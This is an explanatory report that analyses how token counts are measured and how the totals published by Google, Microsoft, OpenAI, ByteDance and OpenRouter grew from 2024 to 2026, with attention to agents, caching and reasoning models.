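# Growth in the Number of Tokens AI Providers Process, 2024–2025

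## What a token count measures

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Google's Gemini, read and write data in small units called tokens. In English, a token is roughly three quarters of a word. Since 2024, several companies that run these models have begun to publish how many tokens they process, and Google's figures have drawn the most attention. In May 2025, its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, reported in *Google I/O 2025* (2025) that the company was processing over 480 trillion tokens a month "across our products and APIs", up from 9.7 trillion a year earlier. (An API lets outside developers send requests to a model and pay by the token.) By that October, the monthly figure had passed 1,300 trillion, or 1.3 quadrillion.

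The fiftyfold rise in token counts from 2024 to 2025 may reflect an equal rise in demand for AI. But a count can also rise because software sends the same text to a model many times, or because a company changes how it splits text into tokens. Telling these causes apart requires some knowledge of what a token is and what companies include in their totals.

### How text becomes tokens

A model works on numbers, so a program called the tokenizer cuts text into pieces, called tokens, and replaces each with its number in a fixed list, the vocabulary. The tokenizer also turns the numbers the model produces back into text. *How Long Is a Piece of String?* (Roberts, Han and Albanie, 2026) describes the trade-off in choosing the size of the pieces. Single characters need only a short vocabulary but make every text very long. Whole words make the text short but need an enormous vocabulary, and a word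 missing from it causes trouble. Most developers choose something in between. Byte-pair encoding, a common method, repeatedly merges the most frequent pair of neighbouring pieces in a large body of sample text into one new piece, until the vocabulary is full. Frequent words end up as one token and rare words as several.

Developers train their tokenizers on different samples of text, so the same text can yield different token counts. *Antidisestablishmentarianism* is five tokens for Gemini and nine for Meta's early Llama models. Roberts and colleagues compared ten tokenizers on eight kinds of text and found that the number of characters per token differed between the highest and lowest tokenizers by about 20 to 50 percent for most kinds, and by 100 percent for emoji and strings of digits. They call the rule that a token is about three-quarters of a word an oversimplification. OpenAI offers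 that rule only as an estimate for English in *Understanding and counting tokens*. DeepSeek's and Mistral's tokenizers average closer to 0.6 words per token for the 10,000 most common English words, and between 0.35 and 0.45 for words drawn at random from a dictionary.

Text in other languages usually takes more tokens than English, and how many more depends heavily on the tokenizer. *The Indic Token Tax in 2026* (2026) reports that Hindi sentences needed 4.78 times as many tokens as their English equivalents with GPT-4's tokenizer and 1.57 times as many with that of its successor, GPT-4o. Serval's *The Invisible Language Tax* (2026) reports that French needs 31 to 58 percent more tokens than English on seven current tokenizers. Token counts also differ between companies for the same English text. When Serval ran a set of English news sentences through the seven tokenizers, six gave between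 52,000 and 54,000 tokens, and the one Anthropic uses for its newest Claude models gave 84,000.

A company can also change its tokenizer partway through a series. When Anthropic changed its tokenizer with Claude Opus 4.7, it warned that the same input could produce up to 1.35 times as many tokens. Summerville, in *Opus 4.7's New Tokenizer*, checked this against real traffic at OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many companies' models. OpenRouter also keeps its own count, at a fixed four characters per token for ordinary English text. Among users who moved from the previous Claude model to the new one, Anthropic's count rose by 32 to 45 percent relative to OpenRouter's. That shift is small beside a fifty-fold rise, but it is large enough to spoil a comparison between two companies, or between two neighbouring quarters at one company.

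### Images, audio and video

Images, audio and video also count as tokens, usually at a fixed rate. In the Gemini API, an image of up to 384 pixels on each side counts as 258 tokens, and a larger one counts as 258 tokens for each tile of 768 by 768 pixels, according to Google's *Understand and count tokens*. Audio counts as 32 tokens a second. For video, Google gives 263 tokens a second in one place and about 100 or about 300, depending on resolution, in another. Google's *Count tokens for Gemini models* says that each page of a PDF counts as an image. OpenAI's *Counting tokens* says that its count for an image depends on the size and the level of detail.

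At these rates, audio and video produce many more tokens than text. A minute of speech at 150 words a minute comes to about 200 tokens as a transcript and 1,920 as a recording. An hour of video at the high-resolution rate comes to about 1.08 million tokens, equivalent to some 800,000 English words. Google also has a newer mode in which the model loads only the parts of a video it needs for the question. Google estimates that this could reduce the count for an hour-long lecture to about 108,000, a tenth as many tokens for the same video and question.

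### Input, output, reasoning and cached tokens

Providers distinguish four kinds of token. Input tokens are the ones a user or program sends to the model, including questions, standing instructions, documents, earlier turns of the conversation and descriptions of any tools the model may use. Output tokens are the ones the model generates. Some of these are reasoning tokens, which the model generates while working on a problem before it answers. OpenAI does not show them as part of the answer but bills them as output, so the output count for a two-line reply can include far more text than the user sees. Cached tokens are input tokens that the provider has recently processed and whose results it has kept, so using them again takes less computation.

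Reasoning tokens count as output, and cached tokens count as input. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025), a study of OpenRouter's records, defines total tokens as input plus output, with reasoning included in output. The large companies seldom define their totals. The research group Epoch AI thinks it "very likely" that Google's total includes both input and output (*Is a compute crunch coming?*, 2026).

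Input and output tokens take different amounts of computing. Epoch AI explains that when a request arrives, the chips process all its input tokens in parallel and store the intermediate results. The model then generates its output one token at a time. For each output token, the chips have to fetch the model's weights (the numbers learned in training) and the stored results from memory again, though one fetch of the weights can serve many users at once. Arithmetic speed limits input processing, while memory speed limits output generation.

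In February 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek published figures for 24 hours of its own service, which Atlas Cloud reprints in *Cross-Node Expert Parallelism*. Each server took in about 73,700 input tokens a second, including cached ones, or produced about 14,800 output tokens, a ratio of five to one. *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (SGLang Team, 2025) reports 52,300 input and 22,300 output tokens a second, or about 2.3 to one, for a DeepSeek model run on different chips with the open-source program SGLang. An output token took more server time than an input token in both cases, but the ratio differed, so no single rate converts one into the other.

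DeepSeek's overview also breaks down a real total. In those 24 hours, its models processed 608 billion input tokens, 342 billion of them cached, and generated 168 billion output tokens. Input and output together come to 776 billion tokens, of which 44 percent were cached input, 34 percent uncached input and 22 percent output.

Prices follow the same order. For GPT-6.1 Sol, one of its models in late 2026, OpenAI charges $2 per million input tokens, $10 per million output tokens and $0.10 per million cached tokens. An output token therefore costs 100 times as much as a cached token, although each adds one to the total.

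### A chat question and an agent task

An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a search engine or a file editor. The model keeps no memory from one call to the next, so the agent software sends the whole history again each time. Suppose an agent makes ten calls. The first contains 5,000 tokens, and each later call contains 1,000 more than the one before, because it adds the model's last reply (500 tokens) and the results from a tool (another 500). The ten calls send 95,000 tokens in total.

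| | Input tokens | Output tokens | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One chat question | 200 | 300 | 500 |
| Agent, first call | 5,000 | 500 | 5,500 |
| Agent, tenth call | 14,000 | 500 | 14,500 |
| Agent, all ten calls | 95,000 | 5,000 | 100,000 |

An agent that makes twenty calls to complete a task uses 290,000 input tokens and 10,000 output tokens, as many as 200 chat questions. Token use grows faster than the number of calls because each call's input is 1,000 tokens longer than the last. The first call has 5,000 input tokens, so *n* calls have 5,000*n* + 1,000 × *n*(*n* − 1)/2. Going from ten calls to twenty triples the total number of tokens.

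Of the 95,000 input tokens in the ten-call task, only 14,000 are new. The other 81,000 are text that the software has sent before. Caching makes the repeated text cheaper but, as *FlowPlan* (2026) points out, does not reduce the number of tokens processed. At the GPT-6.1 Sol prices above, 200 chat questions totaling 100,000 tokens would cost 68 cents. The agent task, which uses the same number of tokens, would cost 24 cents without caching and about 9 cents if all the repeated text came from the cache, excluding the fee for storing it there.

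The agent in this example uses relatively few tokens. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran eight models on 500 real software problems and found that the agents used over 1,000 times as many tokens as a chat about code. Input tokens made up most of the difference.

### Units, and what to ask of a total

Companies report tokens by the minute, the month or the quarter. One billion tokens a minute is 1.44 trillion a day and 43.2 trillion in a 30-day month. Google's 480 trillion a month is therefore about 11 billion a minute, and DeepSeek's 776 billion a day is a little over half a billion a minute.

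Putting two totals in the same unit does not make them comparable. Five questions help:

- Which kinds of token does the total include? Epoch AI, for its own estimates, assumes eight input tokens for every output token at Google. On that assumption only one token in nine is something a model wrote.
- Whose models are they? A company may count only its own models or also those it hosts for others, as Microsoft does for OpenAI. The same token can then appear in two companies' totals. Tokens that pass through a router can appear both in its records and in those of the company that runs the model.
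- Does the total cover the company's own products or only paying customers? Pichai's 480 trillion takes in Google's own services, among them the AI summaries in search, which then had over 1.5 billion users and which appear without anyone asking for them. A narrower Google figure from October 2025, 7 billion a minute, covers only what Google calls "direct API use by our customers". The 6 billion a minute that OpenAI (2025) announced the same month is for its API platform and leaves out ChatGPT, with its 800 million weekly users.
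- Which media? A shift from text to video could raise a total steeply, and the headline figures do not separate the two. Some use may not enter the count at all: OpenAI charges for its GPT-Live-1 voice model by the minute.
- Which period? Microsoft processed over 100 trillion tokens in a quarter of early 2025, 50 trillion of them in the last month, according to a statement that the newsletter Interconnects quotes in *People use AI more than you think*. The average for that quarter is about 33 trillion a month, a third less than the latest month. A figure per minute raises a similar doubt, since it may be an average or a busy moment.

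### Why forecasters watch the number

Forecasters still use token totals, partly because other measures are scarcer. Companies tend to report token counts as absolute numbers and AI revenue, if at all, as a growth rate. In its remarks on the third quarter of 2025, reported by CRN Asia in *Google’s CEO Pichai on six key product areas for business users*, Google said that revenue from products built on its generative models had grown by more than 200 percent, without giving the amounts. In the same remarks, it gave the figure of 7 billion tokens a minute, and one quarter later, in its *Q4 earnings call*, it reported over 10 billion.

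Providers also publish user counts regularly, but these don't measure how much each person uses a product. The Gemini app had over 400 million monthly users in May 2025 and over 650 million by October, a rise of about 60 percent, while queries had tripled since the second quarter. A token total reflects the increase in queries per user, along with any change in the length of queries and answers. Epoch AI uses the growth of Google's total as one proxy for demand but calls it imperfect, because nobody outside the company knows what the tokens consist of or whether small or large models account for the growth.

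## What Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and ByteDance disclosed

### Google's total

Pichai has announced five values for the number of tokens Google processes in a month. At the I/O developer conference in May 2025, he gave 9.7 trillion for spring 2024 and over 480 trillion for that month. He reported over 980 trillion on the second-quarter earnings call in July. On the third-quarter call, in late October, Pichai (2025) reported over 1.3 quadrillion and described it as "more than 20x growth in a year". At the next I/O conference, on 19 May 2026, Pichai (2026) put the total at over 3.2 quadrillion, seven times the figure a year earlier.

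In May 2025 Google described the 9.7 trillion tokens as covering "our products and APIs", and a year later Pichai described the same figure as "across our surfaces". The two phrases evidently mean the same thing, so the five values probably form one series, although Google has never listed what counts as a "surface". Google reported every value except the first as "over" a given number, so those values are minimums.

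The twentyfold growth reported in October 2025 implies a total of at most about 65 trillion tokens for October 2024. At that upper figure, Google's total would have grown more than sixfold since May 2024, well before the company began discussing it publicly.

Google's token count doubled between May and July 2025, while its user numbers rose much less. The Gemini app grew from 400 million to 450 million monthly users, and AI Overviews, the summaries at the top of search results, grew from 1.5 billion to 2 billion. New users can explain only a small part of the doubling. The rest must have come from more requests per person, more tokens per request, or uses of the models that neither user count covers.

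### Did Google's growth slow in 2025?

The October 2025 figure led to a claim that Google's growth was slowing, which was reasonable given the evidence available that autumn. The monthly total rose by 320 trillion tokens from July to October, or about 107 trillion a month, compared with 250 trillion a month from May to July.

The slowdown in absolute growth lasted one summer. Between October 2025 and May 2026, the total rose by 1,900 trillion tokens, or about 270 trillion a month, which is two and a half times the summer's pace and slightly above the pace of May to July.

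The timing of the figures may explain part of the dip. Google dates its announcements but doesn't say in which month it processed the tokens, and the 1.3 quadrillion figure was already public before the October call. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Bests Google in Race for Consumer AI Token Consumption* cited it when covering a report of 18 October. If the figure is for September, monthly volume would have grown by 160 trillion tokens a month in the summer and just under 240 trillion a month afterwards. Summer growth would still be slower, but by a smaller margin.

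Growth rates give the claim more support. A fiftyfold rise in a year is equivalent to growth of 38 percent a month, which doubles the total about every nine weeks. From July to October 2025, the total grew 10 percent a month. Growth then picked up to 14 percent a month from October to May, which doubles the total every five to six months, but this was still far below the earlier rate. Yearly growth fell from 50-fold in May 2025 to over 20-fold that October and just under 7-fold in May 2026.

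Google's growth was almost bound to slow, because a second fiftyfold year would have brought it to 24 quadrillion tokens a month in May 2026, or close to 100,000 tokens a day for every person on Earth. A lower rate does not have to mean that people wanted less. In *Q2 2026 earnings call*, Pichai (2026) said that Google was still "supply constrained", meaning that it could not serve all the demand it had. The token count of a company in that position includes only the demand it managed to serve, and its growth depends partly on how fast the company can install chips.

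### Google's API customers

Google's narrower series, which covers direct API use by its customers, began at 7 billion tokens a minute on the October 2025 earnings call. Alphabet, Google's parent company, reported over 10 billion in February 2026 in its *2025 Q4 Earnings Call* (2026), and Pichai's *Q1 2026 earnings call* (2026) gave more than 16 billion in April. The rate was roughly 19 billion at I/O in May and about 22 billion in July. Rijo's *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (2026) reports that it reached nearly 32 billion in October, and that Alphabet called this a rise of 40 percent in three months. The rate has roughly doubled every six months, with no sign of slowing.

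The first of these figures comes to about 300 trillion tokens a month, or 23 percent of the 1,300 trillion that Google reported in total on the same call. The same calculation for May 2026 gives 820 trillion out of 3,200 trillion, or 26 percent. On both dates, Google processed about three quarters of its tokens outside the customer API, apparently mostly in its own products.

Fortune (2026) described Google's 3.2 quadrillion monthly tokens as "being gobbled up by customers", but the total includes summaries shown above search results, so "customers" would have to mean everyone who sees one. The total may also include use by Google's own programmers, which Pichai mentioned alongside it. In May 2026 Google's internal developer tools were processing over 3 trillion tokens a day, up from half a trillion in March. That is over 90 trillion a month, around 3 percent of the total if it is included,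 and more than nine times what all of Google processed in a month in spring 2024.

The 23 and 26 percent figures hold only if the API rate and the company total count the same things. The API rate covers "first-party" models, which Google developed itself. Google Cloud also sells access to other companies' models, and Google has not said whether the company total includes these. The API share also leaves out some tokens that customers pay for, such as those used by businesses that pay for Gemini in Google's office software and by people who subscribe to the Gemini app.

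Google has reported its company-wide total less regularly than its API rate. In his prepared remarks on the February, April and July 2026 earnings calls, Pichai gave the API rate and counts of large customers, but no company-wide figure. Nearly 150 Google Cloud customers had each used about a trillion tokens in the year to October 2025. By April 2026, 330 customers were above a trillion, including 35 above 10 trillion, and by July nearly 500 were above a trillion.

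Such counts show that heavy use is spreading to more companies, but they are a poor measure of volume. In the April numbers, 35 customers had used at least 10 trillion tokens each over twelve months, and another 295 had used at least one trillion each. Together that is at least 645 trillion tokens, which is less than Google's API was by then handling in a single month.

By October 2026, Google's outside customers were using its API at a rate equivalent to about 1,380 trillion tokens a month, which matched the monthly total for the entire company, including search, a year earlier.

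### Microsoft

Microsoft's figures cover only Foundry, its platform for offering AI models to developers and businesses. The company reported that Foundry processed over 100 trillion tokens from January to March 2025, including 50 trillion in March. It later reported over 500 trillion for the fiscal year that ended in June.

The March figure means that the total for January and February was about 50 trillion, so use in March was roughly double the average of the previous two months. The yearly figure suggests that the rise continued. If Foundry processed no more than 25 trillion tokens a month in the second half of 2024, the average for January and February, those six months would account for at most 150 trillion of the 500 trillion. January to March would account for another 100 trillion, leaving 250 trillion for April to June, or over 80 trillion a month. The estimate is rough because both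 totals are minimums, and it assumes that Microsoft counted the same way each time.

Microsoft's figure of 500 trillion tokens covers a full year, which averages about 42 trillion a month. The 480 trillion Google announced in May 2025 was for a single month.

In *One trillion tokens per day. Is that a lot?*, the investor Tunguz also inferred from Microsoft's data that agents in products such as GitHub and Copilot Studio made up less than 1 percent of the AI work on Azure, Microsoft's cloud. If that is right, almost all of Microsoft's growth up to mid-2025 came from other uses.

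### OpenAI

OpenAI announced at its DevDay conference in October 2025 that its API was processing 6 billion tokens a minute. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, compared this with the 2023 rate in his opening speech, but accounts of the earlier figure differ. A machine transcript on Coconote has "about 300 million tokens per minute", while Willison (2025) recorded 200 million in *OpenAI DevDay 2025 live blog*. The transcript appears to contain an error elsewhere, giving ChatGPT's weekly users as "more than 800 people", but its figure of 300 million is consistent with a PYMNTS report that OpenAI's rate had grown twentyfold in two years.

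OpenAI's API went from processing 13 trillion tokens a month in 2023 to about 260 trillion in October 2025. When the company announced a $122 billion funding round on 31 March 2026, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its APIs "now process more than 15 billion tokens per minute", or about 650 trillion a month. Growth had sped up slightly, from around 14 percent a month over the two years to October 2025 to around 17 percent a month in the half-year after. OpenAI does not say whether the 15 billion includes Codex, its coding agent, which had over 2 million weekly users at the time and was growing by more than 70 percent a month. If it does, the API rate no longer reflects only the use of outside developers' products.

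A year after the 6 billion figure, OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) opened by reporting 1.2 billion weekly users without giving a token rate. The March figure is therefore the last one for OpenAI in the table below.

### ByteDance and China's national total

ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, reports how many tokens its Doubao models, which run the chatbot of the same name, process each day. The daily total rose from 120 billion in May 2024 to 12.7 trillion in March 2025, a hundredfold increase in ten months. It passed 30 trillion in September 2025 and 50 trillion in December, then reached 120 trillion in March 2026 and 180 trillion in June.

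ByteDance's token count grew the fastest of the four companies'. Its March 2026 figure is a thousand times that of May 2024, 22 months earlier. Doubao's daily total grew by a factor of 2.4 in the first three months of 2026 and 1.5 in the next three, although the absolute increases were similar, at 70 trillion and then 60 trillion tokens a day.

China's official national total for March 2026 was 140 trillion tokens a day. ByteDance's 120 trillion would be 86 percent of that, leaving 20 trillion for all the country's other companies, including Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and DeepSeek.

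The figures of 120 trillion tokens a day for ByteDance and 140 trillion for China in March 2026 are hard to reconcile with an estimate by the market research firm IDC, which put ByteDance's share of the Chinese cloud market for AI models at 49.2 percent in early 2025. At that share, a national total of 140 trillion would mean ByteDance processed about 69 trillion tokens a day, while 120 trillion for ByteDance would mean a national total of about 244 trillion.

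A difference in definitions seems more likely to explain most of the gap than growth in ByteDance's share. For growth alone to explain it, ByteDance would have had to go from about half the market to six sevenths in the year between the two measurements, while its competitors were also expanding. A cloud share covers models that companies rent out to customers, whereas Doubao's total can also include ByteDance's own apps, which have a very large audience. ByteDance could therefore hold half of the cloud market and a much larger share of all tokens. The national total may also miss some of what companies process inside their own products, and ByteDance may count some use outside China. Without a published definition for either total, dividing one by the other does not give a reliable market share.

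### The series side by side

The table converts all figures to trillions of tokens per 30-day month. If a company did not name the period a figure covers, the table gives the date of the announcement.

| | Google, all products and APIs | Google, customer API | Microsoft, Foundry | OpenAI, API | ByteDance, Doubao |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | | | | 13 | |
| May 2024 | 9.7 | | | | 3.6 |
| March 2025 | | | 50 | | 380 |
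| May 2025 | 480 | | | | |
| Year to June 2025 (average) | | | 42 | | |
| July 2025 | 980 | | | | |
| September–October 2025 | 1,300 | 300 | | 260 | 900 |
| December 2025 | | | | | 1,500 |
| February 2026 | | 430 | | | |
| March–April 2026 | | 690 | | 650 | 3,600 |
| May–June 2026 | 3,200 | 820 | | | 5,400 |
| July 2026 | | 950 | | | |
| October 2026 | | 1,380 | | | |

Each column gives a fair idea of one company's growth, but comparing companies across a row is unreliable because the columns measure different things. In autumn 2025, Google appears to process five times as many tokens as OpenAI based on Google's total, but only about 15 percent more based on its API figure. A PYMNTS article cited OpenAI's 6 billion tokens a minute alongside Google's 1.3 quadrillion a month, under a headline about OpenAI winning the race for consumer use. Neither number measures consumer use, because OpenAI's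 excludes ChatGPT and Google's combines consumers with businesses and developers.

The number of tokens ChatGPT would add to OpenAI's total is unknown, but it would have had to add about 1,040 trillion a month for OpenAI to match Google that October. Spread across 800 million weekly users, that is about 43,000 tokens per user per day, or more than 80 short chat questions. This is implausibly high for people who ask a few questions a day, which suggests that Google was ahead. It is less implausible for people who upload long documents or have the model read web pages, and nobody outside OpenAI knows how usage divides between the two groups.

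Adding Microsoft's figures to OpenAI's could count some tokens twice. ByteDance's total in mid-2026 was higher than Google's, 5,400 trillion to 3,200 trillion, but ByteDance's figure is for June and Google's is for May, and neither company has defined its total.

The most comparable figures in the table are those for Google's and OpenAI's APIs in spring 2026, when Google reported 16 billion tokens a minute and OpenAI 15 billion. OpenAI's figure was four weeks older, and at its rate of growth it would have passed Google's in that time. The gap is also only 7 percent, and two companies' tokenizers can differ by more than that on the same text.

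## Why each request came to use more tokens

A provider's token total is the product of three numbers:

tokens = users × requests per user × tokens per request

The first two factors measure how many people have a product and how often they use it. The third measures the size of each request, which can grow even if nobody uses AI more often. Because the factors multiply, moderate growth in each produces a very large rise in the total. Google's fiftyfold rise in the year to May 2025 would need only a 3.7-fold rise in each.

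Agents make it harder to separate growth in the number of requests from growth in their length. A person thinks of a request as a question or a task, but in API records every call to a model is a request. In those records, agents raise both the number and the length of requests, even if their users want no more done than before.

### Request length on OpenRouter

The most detailed public evidence on the third factor comes from OpenRouter. Aubakirova and colleagues, who work at OpenRouter and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, analysed its records of billions of requests, totalling over 100 trillion tokens. The records cover about two years up to November 2025, and most of the analysis covers the last 13 months. Each record includes the time, the model, the number of input and output tokens, and whether the model called a tool. The researchers never saw the text of the requests.

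To find out what people used the models for, the study relied on labels that OpenRouter had given to a random sample of about 0.25 percent of prompts and replies. The sample came only from users who had agreed to share data in return for lower prices. A Google Cloud classifier read up to the first 1,000 characters of each prompt and assigned it a subject from a fixed list, with a confidence score. The study dropped labels that scored below 0.5 and merged the rest into broad categories such as programming, roleplay and translation. A long prompt's label depends only on its opening, since 1,000 characters is about 250 tokens, or just over 1 percent of a 20,000-token coding prompt.

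Prompt and reply lengths can be counted without a classifier, so those figures are more reliable. The average prompt grew from about 1,500 tokens in early 2024 to over 6,000 in late 2025, and the average reply grew from about 150 to 400. The average request therefore grew nearly fourfold, from about 1,650 tokens to 6,400, and longer prompts account for 95 percent of the increase. The paper's separate series for prompt and reply combined rises less, from under 2,000 tokens in late 2023 to over 5,400 two years later. The two series probably average over different periods, since an average prompt of 6,000 tokens can't be part of an average request of 5,400. Taken together, they show growth of roughly three- to fourfold.

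OpenRouter's total token count grew faster than the length of its requests. The total rose from roughly 10 trillion tokens a year to more than 100 trillion by mid-2025, according to Aubakirova and colleagues, and OpenRouter (2026) reports at least tenfold growth in every year since its founding. If request length rose fourfold at a steady pace over 20 months, it rose about 2.3-fold in any 12 months. A tenfold rise in tokens over a year would therefore require more than four times as many requests. On this rough estimate, the increase in requests contributed more to OpenRouter's growth than the increase in their length, although some of the new requests came from developers who had previously bought directly from model companies.

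### Reasoning models and programming

Reasoning models handled almost none of OpenRouter's tokens at the start of 2025 and more than half by late that year. That share counts all the tokens in these models' prompts and replies, not just the reasoning. Reasoning tokens are part of the reply, and replies made up about 400 of the 6,400 tokens in an average request, so reasoning tokens were at most about 6 percent of OpenRouter's total, even at the end of the period.

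The move to reasoning models was also only partly the users' choice, because developers who just wanted the newest model got reasoning with it. Aubakirova and colleagues attribute the move both to users' preference for models that can follow several steps and to the release of new models such as GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3.

Programming did much more to lengthen requests. Its share of tokens rose from about 11 percent in early 2025 to over 50 percent in November, though the first figure is less certain because consistent labels begin only in May. Programming prompts often exceeded 20,000 tokens, because understanding or debugging code requires including it in the prompt. Prompts in the other categories stayed short and changed little.

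A shift towards programming raises the average request length even if coding requests get no longer. Suppose programming requests are always four times as long as others, the top of the paper's range. If programming then grows from 11 to 50 percent of tokens, it grows from 3 to 20 percent of requests, and the average request gets about 50 percent longer. That is well short of a fourfold rise, so coding requests themselves must have grown a good deal too.

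### Agents in 2026

OpenRouter's later data suggest that Aubakirova and colleagues were premature in concluding, from the longer prompts and the growing use of tools, that agents had become the default way of using models. Every month, the company now classifies each API key (the code that identifies a developer's software) as human, agentic or mixed, based on how often the key calls tools, how many turns its conversations have and how quickly its requests follow one another. EconoTimes' *Agentic-Labeled Keys Accounted for 76% of OpenRouter's October Token Volume* (2026) reports that agentic keys accounted for 8 percent of tokens in October 2025 and 76 percent a year later. Mixed keys may hide some agent traffic, but on these figures agents explain little of the growth up to autumn 2025 and most of the growth since.

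OpenRouter processed just over 1 trillion tokens a day in late November 2025 and more than 10 trillion a day by August 2026. It processed 790 trillion in October 2026, nearly 25 times its January total. In the week to 22 November it reached 210 trillion, or 30 trillion a day, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026). That daily rate is more than three times that of OpenAI's whole API in October 2025.

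Most of these tokens are text that a model has already processed. According to OpenRouter's *Cache is Crucial* (2026), cached input made up just under 90 percent of agents' tokens in September 2026, up from about 60 percent in January. Output, including reasoning, made up about 1 percent. For API keys used by people, output was around 12 percent, and new input was still the majority. Longer agent sessions could explain the rise in agents' cached share, but so could better caching by the companies that run the models.

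If September's shares held in October, agentic keys would have processed about 600 trillion tokens that month, of which about 540 trillion were repeats and only about 60 trillion were new input or output. Human keys, at a seventh of the agentic volume, would have processed around 85 trillion. OpenRouter's total for January was about 32 trillion. So although repetition greatly inflates the 25-fold rise, human keys alone would have used more than twice as many tokens in October as the entire platform had nine months earlier.

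### Whom the records miss

OpenRouter handles a small part of the market. In late 2025 it was processing about 30 trillion tokens a month, around 2 percent of Google's total. SaaStr's *Agents Just Passed Humans in Token Usage*, based on an interview with the company's chief operating officer, puts OpenRouter's share at roughly 1 percent of the world's AI traffic at a time when it was processing 28 trillion tokens a week.

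Its records leave out consumer apps such as ChatGPT and the Gemini app, AI summaries in search, large firms that buy directly from model makers, and models that people run on their own machines. The remaining usage leans towards developers who like to switch between models and towards hobbyists, with roleplay accounting for over half of the tokens for models with freely downloadable weights. Promotions can also distort the data, as when xAI temporarily gave away a popular coding model.

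Aubakirova and colleagues, three of whom work for OpenRouter, call the platform a representative view of how people use language models. This is plausible for independent developers but a poor description of Google, which processes about three quarters of its tokens outside its customer API. Few people paste 20,000 tokens of code into Google Search, but a search summary may require the model to process several web pages, so Google's average request isn't obviously shorter than OpenRouter's.

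### Tests of answer length

Usage records reflect changes in both the models and what people ask, so isolating the models' effect requires a test with fixed questions. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, ran the same questions on two generations of Google's fast, inexpensive model and found that Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning used about 17 times as many tokens as Gemini 2.0 Flash. The Decoder's *Google boasts 1.3 quadrillion tokens each month*, which draws heavily on this comparison, adds that the newer model cost up to 150 times as much on reasoning tasks. The increase in tokens explains only part of that, and the rest implies a price per token about nine times higher.

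Anthropic's models also came to produce more tokens per request. In the benchmark runs used for Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*, Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced two to three times as many output tokens as Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Turning on its extended thinking mode multiplied the output by another 10 to 20. A developer who moved from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking could therefore have seen 20 to 60 times as many output tokens per request.

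These tests measure output tokens, but most of the tokens in real traffic are input. The table shows the effect of a 17-fold increase in output on three kinds of request: the short chat question and the agent's tenth call from the earlier example, and the average OpenRouter request of early 2024.

| | Input tokens | Output before | Output after | Growth in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short chat question | 200 | 300 | 5,100 | 10.6-fold |
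| Average OpenRouter request, early 2024 | 1,500 | 150 | 2,550 | 2.5-fold |
| Agent, tenth call | 14,000 | 500 | 8,500 | 1.6-fold |

Reasoning can therefore greatly increase the number of tokens a chatbot uses to answer short questions, yet have only a modest effect on a coding agent's token count. OpenRouter's average reply grew less than threefold, far short of 17-fold, even as reasoning models came to handle more than half of its traffic.

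One reason for the gap is that benchmark questions are hard. Developers choose them to separate good models from better ones, so they tend to come from advanced mathematics, science and programming, where long reasoning improves the answers. The Decoder points out that even "Hi" can set off dozens of internal steps in a reasoning model, but a difficult proof requires far more. A benchmark also gives every question to the model under test at a fixed reasoning setting, whereas some real requests go to older models or models without reasoning, and some users turn the setting down.

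Benchmark answers can also get shorter from one model to the next. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) compares two OpenAI models at equal accuracy on FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems. In April 2025, o4-mini at its high reasoning setting needed about 43 million output tokens to solve roughly 27 percent of the problems. In December, GPT-5.2 at its low setting needed about 5 million, roughly a ninth as many, to solve the same share. Anthropic also made Claude's reasoning much more concise between Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.

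So the 17-fold jump came partly from the wordiness of the first reasoning models, and later models reversed some of it. But the comparison holds accuracy constant, which users rarely do, since many give a better model harder problems. Epoch AI, answering an essay by the philosopher Toby Ord, agrees with him that training for reasoning helps models largely by letting them make good use of longer outputs, and that harder tasks often need more steps. The number of tokens used for each particular task can fall while the average request gets longer, because people keep moving on to tasks that models previously couldn't do.

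### Computing effort or adoption?

When Google announced in October 2025 that it was processing 1.3 quadrillion tokens a month, The Decoder called the figure "mostly window dressing". It argued that the number mainly reflects computing effort and is a poor measure of how many people use Google's models or what they get out of them. It thought the growth most likely came from Google's switch to reasoning models such as Gemini 2.5 Flash, with images, audio and video adding an unknown amount. But Pichai has defended token counts as a proxy for adoption.

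The Decoder's explanation could account for a lot of the growth up to May 2025, but probably not all of it. Even if every request at Google had become 17 times as long in that year, input included, the fiftyfold rise in tokens would still have required about three times as many requests. If requests had become only three to four times as long, as they did on OpenRouter, the rise would have required 13 to 17 times as many. Neither figure is a firm limit, since a large shift to video could lengthen requests by more than 17 times. More requests also don't necessarily mean that people asked for more, because Google was adding AI summaries to searches that people were making anyway.

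OpenRouter's data are also evidence against the idea that tokens measure computing effort. By late 2026, agents' token totals on OpenRouter were made up largely of cached tokens, so they overstated both the load on the chips and the amount of use.

Google's published figures allow a more direct check for the following year. Between May 2025 and May 2026, the Gemini app grew from 400 million to over 900 million monthly users and its daily requests rose more than sevenfold, so requests per user roughly tripled. Over the same period, Google's company-wide token total rose 6.7-fold, from 480 trillion to 3,200 trillion a month.

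If the Gemini app were typical of Google as a whole, the growth in requests would account for the entire rise in tokens, and the average request would not have grown longer. This supports Pichai's explanation, at least for that year. It also fits the possibility that requests lengthened mainly when reasoning models arrived, mostly before mid-2025, and that more concise reasoning then offset longer inputs. The Decoder's explanation could therefore be largely right for the growth it covered but not for the growth that followed.

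But the app is only one of Google's products, and Google doesn't publish its share of the total. Suppose the app used 10 percent of Google's tokens in May 2025, or 48 trillion a month. If its requests then became three times as long while their number rose sevenfold, it would have used about 1,010 trillion a month a year later, and Google's other token use would have had to grow fivefold to reach the reported total. If the app's requests had instead become half as long, it would have used about 170 trillion, and the other use would have had to grow sevenfold. Both cases fit the published figures, so those figures don't show whether the app's requests got longer or shorter.

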